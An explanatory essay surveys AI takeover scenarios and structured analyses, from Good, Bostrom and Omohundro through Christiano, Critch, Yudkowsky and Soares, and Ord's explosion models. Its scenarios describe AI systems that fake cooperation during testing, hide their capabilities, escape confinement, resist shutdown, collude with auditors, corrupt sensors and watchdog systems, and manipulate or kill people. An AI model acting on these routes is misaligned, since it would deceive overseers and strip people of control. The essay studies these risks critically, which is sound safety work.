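# How AI systems could take over: the scenarios and the structured analyses

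## What is an AI takeover scenario?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which control of the future passes from people to artificial intelligence systems. The statistician I. J. Good touched on this possibility in 1965. Since the 2000s, researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm, have written a growing number of stories about how a takeover might happen. Others in the field have tried to restate those stories so that people can compare them, test them or assign them probabilities.

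The researchers Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven prominent takeover stories in 2021 and gave a definition broad enough to fit all of them. They define an AI takeover as a scenario where "the most consequential decisions about the future get made by AI systems" whose goals are undesirable by human standards. This does not require violence, a sudden event, a single dominant system or human extinction. The definition excludes a dictatorship supported by obedient AI, because a person still makes the decisions. It also excludes an attack in which an AI system destroys both civilisation and itself, because the system makes no decisions afterwards. Policy documents mostly use the wider term "loss of control", which means that people become unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

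In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than any person, whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. While people can still stop the machine, cooperating with them may be its best way to calculate more decimals. Once it expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, it attacks immediately, both to remove a threat and to use the physical resources people occupy.

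*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the other case, in which there is no attack. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that are very good at hitting measurable targets such as profit or a reported sense of security. People do get richer for a while. But human reasoning gradually becomes less able to compete with machine reasoning, which keeps improving through trial and error, until people have no real influence over where society is going. Christiano thought there might be no particular moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong.

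Almost everyone would call the pi machine's attack a takeover. The gradual case is more open to dispute. Christiano himself expected legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' purposes were really so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The phrase "undesirable by human standards" does not specify whose standards count.

### Stories and structured analyses

A takeover scenario is a causal story that runs from the development of some AI system to the outcome, and each event in it should help bring about the next. A structured analysis breaks takeover into parts. Clarke and Martin, for example, sorted the stories by variables such as how suddenly AI capabilities increase. Other analysts list the premises that would all have to be true for a takeover to happen and estimate a probability for each, or draw a causal model that shows which failures would have to combine.

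Researchers use both scenarios and structured analyses because they have no past takeovers to count. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, pointed out that there are no actuarial statistics for AI catastrophe, as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precise, well-confirmed model for calculating its likelihood, as there is for some proposed physics accidents. A good scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it is much weaker evidence that the chain is likely, because every added detail must also come true. Christiano wrote of his own scenarios that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and he emphasized the general pattern instead.

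### Four things a scenario has to explain

However a story runs, a sceptical reader can fairly ask its author to explain four things:

1. Why the systems' goals are wrong. Developers do not normally set out to build a machine with bad goals, so something has to come between what they intend and what they get.
2. Why people build and deploy the systems anyway. Perhaps the danger is invisible until late, or perhaps people see it and go ahead because a rival would otherwise get there first.
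3. How the systems come to hold power. They may seize it, or people may hand it over a little at a time because the systems do useful work.
4. Why people cannot reverse the outcome. Companies recall faulty products and governments repeal bad laws, and the author has to say why nothing similar works here.

In Christiano's gradual scenario, AI systems have the wrong goals because society can only train them on what it can measure. People keep deploying the systems because they bring wealth, and states that slow deployment fall behind economically and militarily. People give the systems power through ordinary delegation. They cannot take it back because repairing the measurements has become too complex for human reasoning, so they delegate that work too.

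The four answers depend on one another. A scenario in which an AI system becomes unstoppable within days needs little explanation of why people kept deploying it, because nobody had time to reconsider. If the same events take ten years, the scenario needs a reason why people carried on as evidence of the danger accumulated.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Most authors attribute the wrong goals to misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Developers of modern AI choose an objective, which is a way of scoring a system's behaviour, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the system towards higher scores. The developers do not write the system's goals into it line by line.

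Outer misalignment occurs when the training objective rewards something other than what people want. Suppose a city wants less crime but can only score its policing system on reported crime. Reported crime is a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. The system can raise its score by preventing burglaries or by discouraging victims from reporting them. If the second is easier, training pushes the system towards it. Outer misalignment comes in degrees, since some proxies follow the real aim much more closely than others.

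Inner misalignment occurs when the system ends up with a goal other than the objective it was trained on. Suppose the city found a perfect measure of actual crime. Training could still produce a system whose real goal is to avoid being shut down, because such a system would also work hard to reduce crime for as long as doing so kept it running. Human evolution is a loose analogy, since natural selection favoured whatever spread genes but produced people who care about many other things and use contraception. A better measure of crime would help with outer misalignment but might do nothing for inner misalignment.

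Neither kind requires the system to misunderstand anyone. A capable system might know exactly what its developers wanted but have no goal that leads it to act accordingly. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that by "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that a machine could have this skill in full while lacking whatever else a grasp of morality requires. The reply seems sound. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it is only about what is possible and doesn't estimate how often training will produce bad ones.

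### Why most goals give a reason to seek power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference proceedings in 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that even a machine whose only goal is to play chess could be dangerous. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

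The transcript of his 2008 talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess robot as its running example. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it gives a very low rating to actions that let this happen and acts to prevent it. It does this without fear or any built-in wish to survive. The robot also has a reason to acquire more energy, matter and time, because they would let it pursue its goal further. It has a reason to guard that goal against change too, because it would play less chess if someone reprogrammed it to prefer another game.

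The shutdown step fits in one line. Write P(G | on) for the probability that a goal G comes about if the system keeps running, and P(G | off) for the probability if it does not. The system has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever

P(G | on) > P(G | off).

An AI system has a reason to resist shutdown if it could advance its goal by continuing to act, whether that goal is winning at chess, curing a disease or nearly any other. But if staying on would help only a little, and resisting would take a lot of resources or be likely to fail, the attempt is not justified.

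Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers usually speak of power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, which they do because it saves them trouble.

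Giving an AI a modest goal does not necessarily stop it from acquiring ever more resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips and tries to maximise the probability that it has done so. After making them, it might be, say, 99.9% sure of the count. Another inspection could raise that to 99.99%, and each further one would add a little more. If acquiring extra resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it will keep acquiring them to continue checking.

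Omohundro and Bostrom disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money on every trip. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving system would remove all inconsistencies of this kind from itself unless doing so took too many resources. Bostrom saw no general reason to expect that. An agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and may save effort. Bostrom's version is easier to defend, because an agent that plans ahead has a reason to preserve itself even if its preferences are somewhat inconsistent.

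The claim also has limits that later retellings often omit. It applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent that cannot easily gather resources may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. Bostrom was most confident about a single superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he admitted that other powerful agents complicate matters in ways he did not fully understand. This gap matters because many later scenarios involve large numbers of competing systems. The arguments also assume agents that already have goals and plan for them, and do not establish that training produces such agents.

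### Takeoff, decisive advantage and warning shots

How AI systems gain power, and whether people can take it back, depends heavily on how much time people have. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers call it fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. In a fast takeoff, a laboratory might go within a few months from a system about as good as its own engineers to one whose work no engineer can check. In a slow takeoff, companies would deploy many intermediate systems first. Christiano thought that the basic problems would be much the same in either case, but that in a fast takeoff they would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

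A fast takeoff could give one system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such a lead depends on the situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A battalion with machine guns is one example. Violent seizure scenarios usually require this kind of advantage, but the gradual handover does not, because no single system has to defeat everyone else.

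A warning shot is a small or medium accident caused by misaligned AI that could prompt a response before a catastrophe. Christiano imagined an automated corporation that takes its investors' money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defends itself when people try to decommission it. Events like these would make it harder to explain why people keep deploying similar systems. But he thought that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without a clear warning they may not agree to expensive precautions.

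### From Good to the loss-of-control studies

The literature begins with Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Four decades later, Yudkowsky reported that he could find no major works to cite on AI as a global catastrophic risk, and his own chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), became one of the first. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. In March 2019, Christiano published an alternative to the scenario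 of a sudden seizure of power. In 2021, Andrew Critch described an economy of automated companies that humans can no longer control, Clarke and Martin compared the existing scenarios, and Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for takeover risk into premises and gave each a probability. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that ordinary training methods would probably lead to takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gave a full scenario with dates in April 2025. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published studies of loss of control, written largely for governments and AI companies.

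## How could one system take over quickly?

In the oldest takeover scenario, a single AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, and uses its lead to take control before anyone can respond. The rapid gain comes from the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow once machines were better than people at designing machines. But his argument also assumes that better designs don't become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Otherwise, the improvements would shrink and the process would stall.

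Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compared an AI improving itself to a nuclear reactor, where the growth of the reaction depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. In the first working reactor, in 1942, that number was about 1.0006. Suppose that each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k more of about the same size. If k is 0.9994, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, the process keeps growing. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI might make a huge jump after passing some threshold, even if progress had been slow until then. The comparison shows that a threshold is possible, but it is not evidence that AI research is near one. Nobody has measured k for AI the way physicists could for a reactor.

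The chapter also argued that people underestimate what such a jump would mean. Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" makes people picture Einstein, when the useful comparison is between humans and mice. Human intelligence produced both guns and money, but people who are picturing Einstein can easily conclude that intelligence is no match for either. On this view, the range from the least able person to Einstein is a small dot on a scale that starts with the amoeba. A system that reached the human range could soon surpass it, in persuasion and long-term strategy as well as in mathematics.

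### Bostrom's equation and his four phases

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the missing assumption into an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes.

As an illustration with invented units, suppose a system has 10 points of intelligence, its developers supply 10 units of effort a year, and each extra point takes 10 units. The system gains 1 point a year. If the system also works on its own design, supplying as many units of effort a year as it has points, total effort rises to 20 units and the gain to 2 points a year. At 90 points, total effort is 100 units and the gain is 10 points a year. But if each extra point by then takes 100 units instead of 10, the gain is back to 1 point a year and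 there is no intelligence explosion.

Bostrom expected the effort put into improving an AI system to rise and recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it, to fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, explains why effort would rise. A project can buy far more hardware, and human-level AI would attract interest and investment. After a "crossover" point, much of the effort would come from the system itself. The case for falling recalcitrance is weaker now than when he made it. It relied partly on spare computing power and on libraries of text that a new system could quickly absorb. These are one-off gains, and developers have already used much of both to build present systems. The case for rapid improvement therefore depends mostly on how much the system contributes to its own development.

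Bostrom's takeover scenario then runs through four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own design, although at first they do most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. Each improvement now also improves the improver, and capability rises steeply. The system uses its skill at AI design to acquire other skills, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research.
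3. **Covert preparation.** The system makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out, then gathers computing power and influence.
4. **Overt implementation.** Once the system is strong enough not to need secrecy, it acts openly. It may attack people directly, or they may die as a side effect when it takes over the resources they live on.

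He warned readers not to fix on the details, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any he could describe.

### The treacherous turn

The third phase depends on what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win, as his pi machine did. He used the idea to argue against a proposal to watch a new AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. A system with bad goals also has a reason to behave well there, because that is how it gets released. Its behaviour might even improve as it became more intelligent, and developers would wrongly conclude that it was becoming safer.

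Good behaviour from a weak AI system is better evidence of safety if an unsafe system at that level would be bad at pretending. If safe and unsafe systems both pass every test, developers learn nothing from a pass. If an unsafe system slips up in one test out of ten, and the tests are independent, it passes twenty in a row only about 12% of the time, so a clean record is substantial evidence of safety. A sceptic can therefore argue that people could catch unsafe systems at an intermediate stage, when the systems are clever enough to attempt deception but still bad at it. A faster takeoff shortens that stage and gives people fewer chances to catch one.

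Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no deception. An AI wants to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do that only by being helpful, but once it is strong, it can do it by putting electrodes into the sponsor's brain. The AI never hides its goal, which stays the same, so a test for lying would find nothing.

### Two later retellings

Bostrom's story begins with a project that sets out to build a self-improving machine. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, begins with a routine experiment. A researcher at a fictional technology company reruns an automated search for better learning programs on a larger scale, because a peer reviewer asked for more runs. One run produces an agent that learns unusually well. The agent has absorbed text from the internet, including stories about a paperclip-maximising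 AI called Clippy. It reasons that it might be Clippy, that Clippy would gain an enormous reward, and that it should therefore act as Clippy would. It breaks out of its software environment, copies itself onto other people's computers and uses the extra computing power to become more capable.

Gwern cited published machine-learning research for many of the steps. He also changed three parts of the causal chain: nobody has to intend to build a self-improving system, the bad goal comes from ordinary training data, and capability grows through more copies and more hardware, without the system having to rewrite its own code brilliantly. The citations make individual steps more believable, but they are weaker evidence for the whole sequence. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Gwern's defenders can fairly answer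 that the steps are not all necessary, because a capable system would try another route when one failed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous math problems. Sable does much of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. During the run, it works out that its goals differ from the company's, and it arranges its work so that the next round of training will leave its plan intact. Galvanic then rents Sable out to businesses. Copies escape to outside computers, acquire money and recruit people, some of whom don't know they are working for an AI.

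Sable delays making itself superintelligent because it cannot be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals, which is its own version of the alignment problem. It also needs people to run the power stations and chip factories. It causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for labour and medicine, and makes itself far more intelligent only after it has secured its position. This reverses Bostrom's order, in which the intelligence explosion comes before the covert preparation. The story then depends less on a sudden gain in capability, but people have more time to notice.

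Yudkowsky and Soares say they invented the path to takeover in their scenario and are confident only in the outcome. Yudkowsky had defended this kind of prediction in his earlier chapter by comparing it to a friend driving you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will arrive. However, you already know that your friend can drive and wants to reach the airport, and nobody is blocking the road. People dispute whether an AI would have the ability or the motive to take over, and it would face opposition.

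### The case for gradual progress

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates two questions that these stories tend to merge: how much more capable than people AI systems can become, and how much time and how many resources reaching that level takes. People who take AI risk seriously have disagreed mostly about the second question.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson thought useful ability comes mostly from a large stock of tools and knowledge, which many people build in small pieces and then trade or copy. He argued that one team does only a tiny part of the world's research, so it would need an extraordinary advantage to outgrow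 everyone else before its ideas leaked. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which brains only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with the same basic design somewhat enlarged and altered, produced the moon landings.

Another objection was that engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and this recursive improvement has not led to an explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same period, Yudkowsky proposed a test. How much would Intel's next generation of chips slow down if its engineers could only use computers from 1998, and how much would progress speed up if they had sealed machines from 2018, ten years in the future? He admitted that he couldn't answer because he did not work at Intel. But the test identifies the right quantity to measure, which is how much the output changes when only the tools improve. In 2013, Yudkowsky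 generalised it to the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes the fullest case for gradual progress. He expected that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because many groups will be competing to build any version that is profitable. He defined slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Some people argue that AI could improve suddenly because ability jumped between chimpanzees and humans. This did not persuade Christiano, since evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation. AI companies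 are selecting for useful abilities, so they would be unlikely to leave such a large gain unexploited until the last moment.

When the two debated in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that someone determined to find precursors can make any technology's development look gradual in hindsight. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slower aeroplanes. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. Smooth progress in a system's abilities can suddenly change what the system can achieve.

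This seems right, and it applies directly to takeover, where the important threshold separates attempts that would fail from those that would succeed. But it addresses only part of Christiano's argument. If progress is gradual, then by the time the first system could beat an undefended world, the world will already be using systems nearly as good, some of them for defence. Kokotajlo has described a slower way one project could still become dominant.

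Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding predictions they disagreed on. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and progress can be faster than Christiano expected without being a sudden jump.

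### How explosive could a software explosion be?

Recent work has expressed the argument mathematically. A software explosion, in which AI systems improve AI programs on existing chips, is the version that matters most for a quick takeover because it doesn't require building new factories first. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) found that the standard model exaggerates how easily runaway growth occurs.

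Let A be a measure of an AI system's capability. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. With r = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of 1, for example, A is 2 after half a time unit, 10 after nine tenths, and infinite after one.

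To find r for software, economists treat AI systems as researchers. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips, C, times the efficiency with which programs use them, A. Putting this into a standard model of research gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If C stays fixed, r is 1 + λ − β, and the explosion condition becomes λ > β, which means the benefit of extra AI researchers has to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

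Ord objected that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in rounds. In each round, a person or system must design a change, train a model with it and put that model to work. He called the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains per round are.

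In an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, which gives infinitely many doublings within four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows 16-fold each year.

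Few researchers expected literally infinite growth, but Ord's correction changes the likely shape of an explosion. He thinks a plausible course starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered how AI might keep shortening the time needed to train its successors, and they also did not expect this to continue indefinitely.

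Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, the process would not be safe, because a year would bring a decade's progress and leave safety research and government little time to keep up. Faster progress would also widen the capability gap that a given delay produces. A rival six months behind is half as capable as the leader if capability doubles every six months, but one sixty-fourth as capable if it doubles every month. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a common belief that automated research would turn even a small lead into an insurmountable one. That would require growth rates to rise, or the leader to grow faster than its rivals, because the ratio between their capabilities stays constant when they all grow exponentially at the same steady rate.

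The software models also fall short of Bostrom's scenario because they measure efficiency, so strictly they describe an explosion only in the quantity of AI labour. Ord noted that even unlimited computing power might not make a system excel at tasks where there is no clear way to score its output. Output can often be scored clearly in coding and mathematics, but mostly not in political strategy or long-term persuasion. A system might therefore improve quickly at AI research and still lack some of the skills it needs in Bostrom's third phase.

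Ord told Wiblin (2026) in an interview that he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one a credible possibility. He also argues in his paper that measurements over a short period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether one happens depends on how returns behave over the whole process.

### Power from almost nothing

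Yudkowsky argued that a highly intelligent system could gain physical power even if it started with no army, factory or bank account. He compared it to humans, who began without impressive teeth or claws but invented the means to dominate other animals. He imagined a system that thinks a million times faster than a person and so could do more than 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He suggested it could use commercial services on the internet to begin acting in the physical world, and then build its own tools.

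The human example supports him on the size of the eventual advantage, but much less on speed. People took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to guns, accumulating knowledge across generations and testing it against the world. Thinking faster does not speed up a crop's growth or a chemical reaction. Ord pointed out that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game if its disadvantage was large enough, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. A superintelligence would waste fewer experiments than people do, but nobody knows how many it would still need.

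Persuading people would be a quicker route, because they already control the laboratories and the weapons. In the 2000s Yudkowsky tested a small part of this claim by playing a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had agreed to keep it confined. By his own account, he persuaded them to release it in three of five games. He did not publish the transcripts, and five games with volunteers are weak evidence about trained staff with procedures to follow. The games do show that people who firmly intend to refuse can still be persuaded.

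The assumption also requires less than it did in 2014. Bostrom had to explain how a system might get from an isolated computer to the internet. Sable starts with an enormous computing cluster, and its developer then connects it to paying customers. Real companies now routinely give AI systems internet access and permission to run code, so a modern scenario can begin with a system that already has some of the resources Bostrom's system had to steal. Writers still have to explain how the system gains control of power stations, factories and armed forces. Yudkowsky and Soares had to make Sable wait at that stage for people to build what it needed.

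## How could people lose control without any system seizing it?

Bostrom's superintelligence and Sable both plan to take power and carry out the plan. In the quieter takeover stories, people give up control in small steps that each look sensible at the time. These stories require AI systems that do a growing number of jobs better than people, and institutions that judge those systems by measurable results, but they don't require an intelligence explosion.

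### Getting what you can measure

Part I of *What failure looks like* contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. To get Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is not enough to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants. No quick test shows whether he reached the right answer, so you have to understand why a piece of advice is good. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

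The earlier example of a city that scores its policing system on reported crime shows how the gap could grow. Suppose the city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 6,000 of them. If the system prevents 1,000 burglaries, reports fall by about 600. If it makes the reporting form so tedious that only half of all victims finish it, reports fall by 1,000 and nobody is safer. At first the system may mostly prevent burglaries, because it can make easy improvements such as better patrol routes. Once those run out, making the form tedious becomes the easier way to reduce reports.

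Residents notice, so the city simplifies the form and adds a yearly survey that asks households whether they have been burgled. This helps for a while, but a system that can predict which households will receive the survey can protect those and neglect the rest, or convince people that they are safer than they are. Christiano expected automated law enforcement to end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, and eventually coercing and manipulating citizens.

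Each repair depends on somebody understanding the latest trick. When the tricks become too complicated, the city trains another AI system to find flaws in the crime figures. That system also needs a score, perhaps the number of flaws officials later confirm. Officials can only confirm flaws they understand, so the system learns to find those and ignore the rest. The city now has a measure of crime and a system for improving it, but no independent way to tell whether either works. Christiano thought that by then millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, would oppose large attempts at reform.

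In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argued that human understanding would fall behind because AI systems would be fast, very numerous, and trained on far more data about their own field than any person could have seen. People who deploy an AI system today usually have to understand the job it will do, but deployment is itself likely to be automated. A city that automated its policing, for example, would then lose the staff who knew how it worked.

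One reader of the 2019 post doubted this step because people could also use AI to improve their own reasoning. That would help if people could tell good help from help that only seems good, but telling them apart is the original difficulty. The objection is still fair, since nobody has shown that this difficulty gets worse faster than the tools for dealing with it improve. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

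### Fixing every failure until nobody can see

In April 2021, Christiano published a longer story centered on the repairs. AI systems run factories and shipping, design the robots that work there and choose which companies to finance. The boom makes people rich, and the American government's priority is to keep it growing as fast as China's. Soon nobody can judge a factory design or a war plan by examining it, so people rely on results. Their investments grow, customers like the products, and American cities stay safe in war games.

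The early failures are easy to recognise. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy also corrupts communications, so that everything there appears to be fine. People change the training so that a system loses reward if anyone later discovers a deception, and they add more ways to discover one. They audit the auditors and watch the city by satellite instead of relying only on its reports.

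These fixes work, because a system that expects people to uncover a fraud next year has a reason not to commit it. But the systems have learned only to avoid anything that people will ever recognise as trouble, not to care about honesty. A system can make sure a camera never shows a burglary either by preventing burglaries or by controlling the camera. While people understand the cameras, prevention is easier. But over time, AI systems come to design, build and guard the cameras, the communications and the police. People train other systems as watchdogs, but some always raise the alarm and others always offer reassurance, and people can no longer tell which are right.

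In the end, the systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the incoming data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The story contains a seizure of power, but it comes so late that people can't foresee or resist it.

A commenter asked why no inspecting system would expose the others when it could earn a large reward for it. Christiano answered that no step of the plan could look clearly bad to people, even after someone had pointed out every catch. The steps' effects might depend on interactions that people can't follow and don't have the resources to simulate. Wei Dai asked why this society doesn't fail sooner, for example because nations and political factions use AI propaganda on one another.

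Christiano accepted that the story was more pessimistic about people's ability to understand events than he was. He also made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and placed the story around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. This combination is improbable, but it is useful because readers can't blame the disaster on careless companies or on systems that secretly acquired some unrelated goal. If the story is coherent, competent people could still lose control because all their remedies rely on evidence that AI systems can manipulate.

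### The Production Web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributed loss of control mainly to competition between companies rather than to any individual system. A "multipolar" world has several powerful actors instead of one dominant one.

His main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to be good enough to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together they mine materials, generate power, put up buildings and manufacture almost anything, until they can operate without any company outside the group. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

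Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its exact objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters set during the software's early training. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators lack the records they need for an audit. American courts don't stop them either, because under competition law they mainly ask whether a company has harmed consumers, and these companies sell excellent goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the factories are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

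Critch then told the story twice more with the roles changed, and all three versions end in extinction. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and the engineering software later helps create the management software. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries require less reporting and attract more business, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the companies down, the governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

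He called the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that walker catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times, and it does not matter much who carries out each step. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. If one company refuses to automate, it loses business to a company that automates, and overall automation continues much as before.

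This is why Critch thought that aligning individual systems would not be enough. Aligning or closing one company leaves its competitors in place and may give them its customers. He wanted researchers to work on the rules of competition too, so that companies and countries could cooperate more and face less pressure to produce regardless of the harm. Some robust processes are useful, and his example was a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to find better ways to control AI risks.

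The argument assumes that competition is so intense that anyone who holds back from automating will fall behind. A reader of the post later pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. Inefficiency and customer objections could slow the process considerably, and perhaps give governments time to act. They would stop it only if they were strong nearly everywhere, because the companies that did automate could keep growing.

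### The Flash Economy and its forerunner

Critch's fast version, the Flash Economy, takes about two years. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its new digital currency. Developers use the software to build organisations that run themselves, find profitable deals and take a share of the proceeds. There are dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict human institutions extremely well, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. One of the organisations starts building free homes, at 10,000 a day and then 100,000. News sites run by these organisations encourage gratitude, and some homeowners receive cars and yachts to discourage them from asking for regulation.

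In the second year, the organisations persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, partly by sending armed drones to some of the leaders. Three of the organisations then build factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week.

Unlike the slow versions, this one gives people little time to notice a pattern and organise. It is also much closer to an ordinary seizure of power, because it involves armed drones pressuring heads of state, which people would not normally call a side effect of competition.

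The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander had described the basic economy in 2016. Critch credited him with the term "ascended economy", meaning a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard human values. For example, one company could mine metal and sell it to another, which makes mining robots and sells them back. Both can grow and add to the economic statistics without selling anything to a person. Critch added an explanation of why the network might form regardless of which companies or machines took part.

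### Would an aligned company do this?

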